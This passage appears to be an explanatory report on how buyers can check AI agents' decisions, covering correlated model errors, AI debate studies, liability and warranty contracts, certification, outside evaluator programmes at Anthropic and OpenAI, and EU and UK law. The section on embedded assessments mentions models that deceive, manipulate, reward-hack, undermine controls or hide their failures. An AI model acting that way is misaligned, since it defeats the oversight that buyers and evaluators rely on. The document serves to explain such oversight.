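Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, but people often disagree about such questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. Mathematics problems with definite answers avoid this difficulty. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). That was about twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so a buyer who tests checkers only in pairs may underestimate how often all the models in a large panel fail together.

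Shared errors are probably worst when nobody yet knows the facts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If a company asks a second model whether to enter a new market, the second answer may add little to the first.

A majority vote can even do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Litvak's reviewers gained much more from working together because an error counted as found if any of them noticed it. A majority vote would have discarded the errors that only one reviewer caught. But keeping every flag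 also keeps the false alarms, so someone still has to separate them from the real errors.

The shop should therefore not treat a second system's agreement as proof that the agent was right. The second system should also get its facts from a different source where possible. If both systems read the outdated 30-day setting, they will both approve the kettle refusal, however different the models are.

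Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test for shared errors that needs no ground truth. The tester asks each model separately about two opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models both do this, they share an error. The shop could ask its checkers whether the terms require a refund and, separately, whether they allow a refusal. But the test misses consistent mistakes. A checker that wrongly applies the 30-day limit will answer no to the first question and yes to the second, just as it would if the refusal were right.

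### Can AI arguments help a person judge?

An AI system can also help a person reach a verdict instead of giving one itself. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the person decides which answer is right. Each system is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the person can recognise the right answer even if they couldn't have found it alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on whether arguments from AI systems help people judge claims accurately. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, and about half of them started with a false belief about it. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, taking three turns each. In the basic debate experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other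 participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned to it. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The debate result is encouraging but modest. Random guessing would score 50%, and the people who saw debates had started from a lower score than those who questioned an adviser. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could also be due to chance with groups of this size. Votes by small groups did better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

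Debate was less dependable when the judge was another AI system. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In an earlier experiment, however, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged debates about COVID-19 claims with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Stronger systems may be harder to judge by any method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which debate did best of four methods, but all four succeeded less often as the system under review grew stronger.

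Most buyers face a different situation, in which an AI system has given its own answer and is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* by asking 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

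Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. For a reviewer whose job is to catch errors, that may be worth some lost accuracy elsewhere. People also caught mistakes by questioning the model in different ways until it contradicted itself. In a second experiment, participants used the internet to research answers from an early version of GPT-4, and they became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Both models are very old as of December 2026, and newer ones may contradict themselves less often when they are wrong.

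Seeing an AI system's verdict can also make a reviewer less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers who saw an AI system's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided fact-checkers when the system was wrong. The kitchen shop could instead have its second system find the current returns policy and the order record and show these to the employee before she sees either system's verdict.

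## Can contracts, certification and liability protect a buyer who cannot check?

A buyer who can't check every decision can try to make someone else pay for the wrong ones. A seller that bears the loss from each mistake has a reason to prevent mistakes that the buyer would never notice. This works only if someone eventually establishes that a decision was wrong and the responsible party can pay.

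Suppose the seller of the kitchen shop's refund agent promises to pay the shop £20 for every wrong decision, which is what each one costs the shop. If complaints reveal only one wrong decision in 100, the seller expects to pay 20p for each, so it has no reason to spend 50p on preventing one. To restore the full incentive, the seller would have to pay £20 ÷ 0.01 = £2,000 per proven wrong decision. With 20 wrong decisions a day, the seller would owe about £146,000 a year. If the contract caps the seller's liability at £50,000, or the seller goes bankrupt, the shop bears most of the loss.

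Liability worked well in the 2011 laboratory market for repairs, but the experimenters enforced it themselves, so no buyer had to prove that a repair had failed.

### Warranties, late payment and audits

With a warranty on the error rate, the shop doesn't have to find every mistake. If the agent makes 60,000 decisions a month and the shop checks a random 300, each error in the sample stands for 200 decisions, so the seller would pay 200 × £20 = £4,000 for it. At an error rate of 1%, the shop finds three errors in an average month and receives £12,000, which equals its loss. But the payments vary a lot, and a seller will charge for taking that risk. In about one month in 20 the sample contains no errors and the seller pays nothing, and in about one month in 12 it contains six or more and the seller owes at least £24,000.

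A simple pass mark is less fair. Suppose the seller guarantees an error rate of at most 1%, and the contract treats more than three errors in 300 as a breach. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would fail in about 35% of months. If the contract allows six errors, that agent fails in only about 3% of months, but an agent with a 2% error rate passes in about 60% of months. The parties also need to agree on who judges the sample. The shop would earn £4,000 for each error its own staff reported, so the seller will probably insist on an independent reviewer.

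The shop could also hold back part of the fee until errors have had time to surface. In the earlier example of slow complaints, staff recognised the pattern around day 90, so a shop that held the fee for 30 days would have paid it long before then. A lender might need to hold the money for years. Contracts that pay per resolved case, by contrast, let the seller bill after the customer has been silent for a few days at most.

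*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a contract that gives the buyer a fixed period to challenge the agent's work. The agent's side first deposits money in escrow, where neither party can spend it, and the buyer must deposit a matching sum to bring a challenge. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. The contract treats unchallenged work as correct, and an error found after the deadline only lowers the agent's reputation score.

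The matching deposit discourages frivolous challenges, but it can discourage justified ones too. Suppose each side deposits £50, the loser forfeits its deposit, and a successful challenge brings the shop £20 in compensation. The shop should challenge a decision only if it is more than about 71% (50 ÷ 70) sure of winning. A buyer who can't judge the agent's decisions will rarely be that sure.

Audit rights give the buyer some of the evidence. Tomašev and colleagues want the parties to agree before work starts how often the agent reports and who may inspect its records. If the records contain trade secrets or personal data, a trusted third party could inspect them instead and report back. The kitchen shop would want the log of every decision, notice before the seller changes the model, and reports of faults other customers have found.

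These rights do little without a promise to pay for errors. In Erlei's simulated markets without liability, AI buyers who could see which repair they got avoided even sellers whose prices removed any incentive to choose the wrong repair.

### Dividing work until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "contract-first decomposition", which means handing over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If a result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the system divides the task into smaller ones, and keeps dividing until each part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. A refund claim divides fairly well:

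| Part of the claim | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Which returns period applies | Compare with the current terms |
| Days since delivery | Calculate from the order record |
| Amount to refund | Compare with the receipt |
| Whether the item arrived damaged | Inspect the item |
| Whether to make an exception | None that everyone accepts |

The first check would have caught the wrong refusal of the kettle claim. But the decision about the wedding present on day 61 cannot be settled by breaking it into smaller parts. The shop could make that decision easy to check by telling the agent to refuse every claim after day 60, but it would then lose the judgement it bought the agent for.

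Some tasks can be divided into parts, but checking each part misses the most important faults. The shop can confirm that every advertisement in a marketing campaign is accurate, the budget adds up and each message went out on time, even if the campaign is aimed at the wrong customers. Each clause of a translated contract might be acceptable alone, even if the translator has used two words for one legal term and so changed how the clauses fit together. A seller paid for each part has little reason to care about such faults.

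Small errors also add up. If a task has ten parts and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task is right only about 90% of the time.

For work that is hard to divide, Tomašev and colleagues suggest an outside auditor, or a vote among several AI agents that rewards those who side with the majority. The vote is a weak safeguard when models make the same mistakes, because an agent that spots an error the others have missed would lose its reward by reporting it.

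Their paper describes a design but reports no trial of it. It acknowledges that negotiating and checking can cost more than a small task is worth, and recommends skipping the procedure for short, low-stakes work. It also warns that some users might be unable to afford thorough checks, and proposes a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

An agent may pass parts of its work to other companies' agents. Under the proposal, the shop would claim against its seller, and the seller against its own supplier. In long chains, a "liability firebreak" would require an agent at a set point either to accept full liability for everything further down the chain or to stop and ask the person in charge for new authority. The shop would then know whom to claim against, but it would still have to prove the error, and the company that accepted liability would still need enough money to pay the claim.

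### When buyers don't understand the certificate

A certificate lets many buyers share the cost of one expert check. *AI Certification* (2021) recommended certification for qualities that users can't easily see, such as fairness and safety against rare threats, but noted that tests for most of them were still under development.

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, show that even a perfectly truthful certificate may not be enough. In their model, two sellers can each offer a basic AI system or a more reliable one, which costs more to build and run and answers more slowly. A certificate tells the truth about reliability, but only a share λ of buyers understands it. The others see just the price and the speed. On average, the reliable system's apparent advantage, before price, is

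λv − ℓ

where v is the value of making fewer errors and ℓ is the cost of waiting longer. Everyone who buys the reliable system gets the full benefit v, whether or not they understood the certificate.

Some invented figures show the effect. Let v be £20 and ℓ be £1, and let the reliable system cost £4 more per customer to run, plus £3 per buyer in the market to develop. Some buyers prefer one seller enough to pay it up to £10 more, perhaps because its system fits their software. If both sellers offer the basic system, each earns £5 per buyer in the market. The middle column shows what a seller would earn, on the same basis, if it alone switched to the reliable system:

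| Buyers who understand the certificate | Profit from switching alone | Sellers that offer the reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £2.00 | None |
| 50% | £3.81 | None |
| 75% | £5.89 | One |
| 100% | £8.25 | Both |

When half the buyers understand, a single reliable seller would make buyers and sellers together about £5.70 better off per buyer. Nobody offers the reliable system, however, because switching would cut the seller's own profit from £5 to £3.81. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. (In the full model, a seller can also pay to make its certificate clear to more buyers.)

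The problem is probably less severe than in the model when confused buyers can copy informed ones or hire an adviser. But people don't always act on a label they understand, as Erlei and colleagues found with participants who could identify the one good system.

Liability doesn't depend on buyers' understanding. In the example with 50%, one seller would switch to a reliable system if selling the basic one meant paying about £3 per customer in compensation for its extra errors. A legal minimum standard could force both sellers to switch. This is worthwhile when fewer errors are worth £20 to each buyer, because the net gain per buyer, £20 − £1 − £4 = £15, exceeds the £6 cost of developing two reliable systems. For buyers who gain only £8 from fewer errors, the standard would do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer standards for particular uses, so that a rule for professional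 legal research doesn't also apply to brainstorming. They also suggest reducing the liability of sellers that pass an audit.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit that compared coding tests with maintainers' judgement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

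METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to trust its judgement, much as a buyer trusts a certificate.

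Being paid by the company it evaluates can also threaten an evaluator's independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc adds that no standards for this work exist yet.

OpenAI chose what its assessors should look at. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for them in September, and that one principle gives it time to fix problems before publication. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They will assess whether its models pursue the aims they are supposed to (alignment), as well as the company's safeguards and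 monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a few models, including their raw reasoning, and some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

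Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that.

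This work matters to buyers because an agent that hides its failures makes every other kind of check less reliable. But the kitchen shop can't use it to find out whether its refund decisions are correct. Those depend on the shop's terms, its order records and the seller's instructions to the agent, which it isn't the evaluators' job to examine. A completely honest model will still refuse to refund the kettle if it reads an outdated 30-day limit.

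Certifying the agent's decisions would require someone to judge a sample of them, which is the expense the shop hoped to avoid. A cheaper certificate could cover the seller's procedures, such as how it keeps logs, announces changes and corrects errors. *AI Certification* points to ISO 9001, a quality management standard, as a model. Such procedures would make errors easier to find and fix, but the certificate wouldn't show how many errors the agent makes.

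### Who should pay for an AI system's mistakes?

Making the developer pay encourages it to build a better system, while making the user pay encourages her to check it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents a theoretical model of this conflict.

A physician is considering a risky operation. It is worth 4 to her, but it harms 30% of patients. When a patient is harmed, the patient loses 20 and the physician loses 4 in reputation. If she has to pay for the patient's loss, the operation is worth 4 − 0.3 × 24 = −3.2 to her, so without more information she won't operate.

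She can consult an AI system that recommends for or against the operation. If the system has sound information, it is always right, and otherwise its answer is no better than a coin toss. She can check a favourable recommendation at a cost of 0.2, and the check exposes an unfounded one 80% of the time. These values come from one of the paper's examples.

Suppose the system has sound information in 60% of cases. If the physician must pay for harm, a favourable recommendation is worth 2.30 to her if she checks it and 1.68 if she doesn't, so she checks. If the developer must pay instead, the physician risks only her reputation. The recommendation is then worth 2.69 to her if she checks it and 3.61 if she doesn't, so she doesn't check.

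The developer can spend money to improve the system, but the physician can't see whether it has, so she won't pay more for a better system. The developer therefore invests nothing unless it is liable. A liable developer keeps improving the system until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in compensation. The next table gives the results for the example's values. The joint gain is the physician's and developer's combined gain minus the harm to patients, the cost of the checks and the developer's investment.

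| Sound information at first | Who pays for harm | Sound information after investment | Physician checks? | Patients harmed per 1,000 | Joint gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Physician | 60% | Yes | 12 | 1.43 |
| 60% | Developer | 72% | No | 42 | 1.38 |
| 80% | Physician | 80% | Yes | 6 | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 16 | 2.19 |

With the weaker system, making the physician pay is slightly better, because her checks matter more than the developer's improvements. With the stronger system, making the developer pay is better, although more patients suffer harm. Checking takes effort and stops some operations that would have gone well. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. A reader who gives extra weight to patients' safety might reasonably reject this way of adding up gains and losses.

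They also consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the physician checked. This keeps her checking, but she may do so only to avoid liability, and a court must be able to establish whether she checked. If buyers could observe the system's accuracy, no compromise would be necessary, because the physician would pay more for a better system and the developer would improve it even if she bore the liability. A certificate that buyers understand would therefore make physician liability work better.

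The model assumes that all harm is discovered and that the liable party pays for it in full. If patients could prove only one case of harm in ten, a liable developer would raise the share of sound information from 60% to about 61%, rather than to 72%. A liable physician would stop checking, because she would expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm. Neither liability rule gives much protection to patients who can't show that a decision was wrong.

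### The law in December 2026

The CMA's March 2026 guidance says that UK businesses are responsible to their customers for what an AI agent does, as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A firm that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the guidance isn't legally binding but shows what the regulator expects.

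The customer with the kettle can therefore make a claim against the shop without knowing who built its agent. But if the agent's seller caused the error, the shop has to recover its loss through its contract with the seller, so the warranty and the logs matter even when the customer's case is clear.

The position is less certain when shoppers use AI systems themselves. In *I'm a consumer rights expert*, an article for the consumer group Which?, Downes explains that it isn't clear who is responsible if an AI platform directs someone to a fraudulent retailer, or whether the usual ways of recovering money through a card provider would apply.

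The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the producer was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume some of what the injured person would otherwise have to prove.

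The directive would help a patient injured by a defective AI system, but it does little for most buyers of decisions. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from an unjustly refused refund or a year of bad marketing. As De Chiara and colleagues note, the EU also withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some claims easier by presuming fault.

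The EU's AI Act could make errors easier to prove, because it requires logs, human oversight and a suitable level of accuracy for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary refund agents. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, a borrower whom an agent wrongly rejects can't rely on these requirements.

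### What insurance can cover

An insurer can pay when a small seller cannot, but ordinary business policies may exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Insurers are cautious partly because a faulty update to a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once.

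Some insurers sell separate cover. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that underperform. Armilla first assesses the system, and the policy can pay if performance later falls below the expected level. It could cover an agent whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85% since the cover began, but not one that was 85% accurate from the start, even though both now make mistakes equally often.

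To prove such a fall, the shop would need two random samples of decisions judged by the same standard, one from the start of the cover and one from after the decline. Reliably detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140 checks per sample. Proving a fall from 99% to 98% would cost £23,000, as much as the earlier comparison of two good agents.
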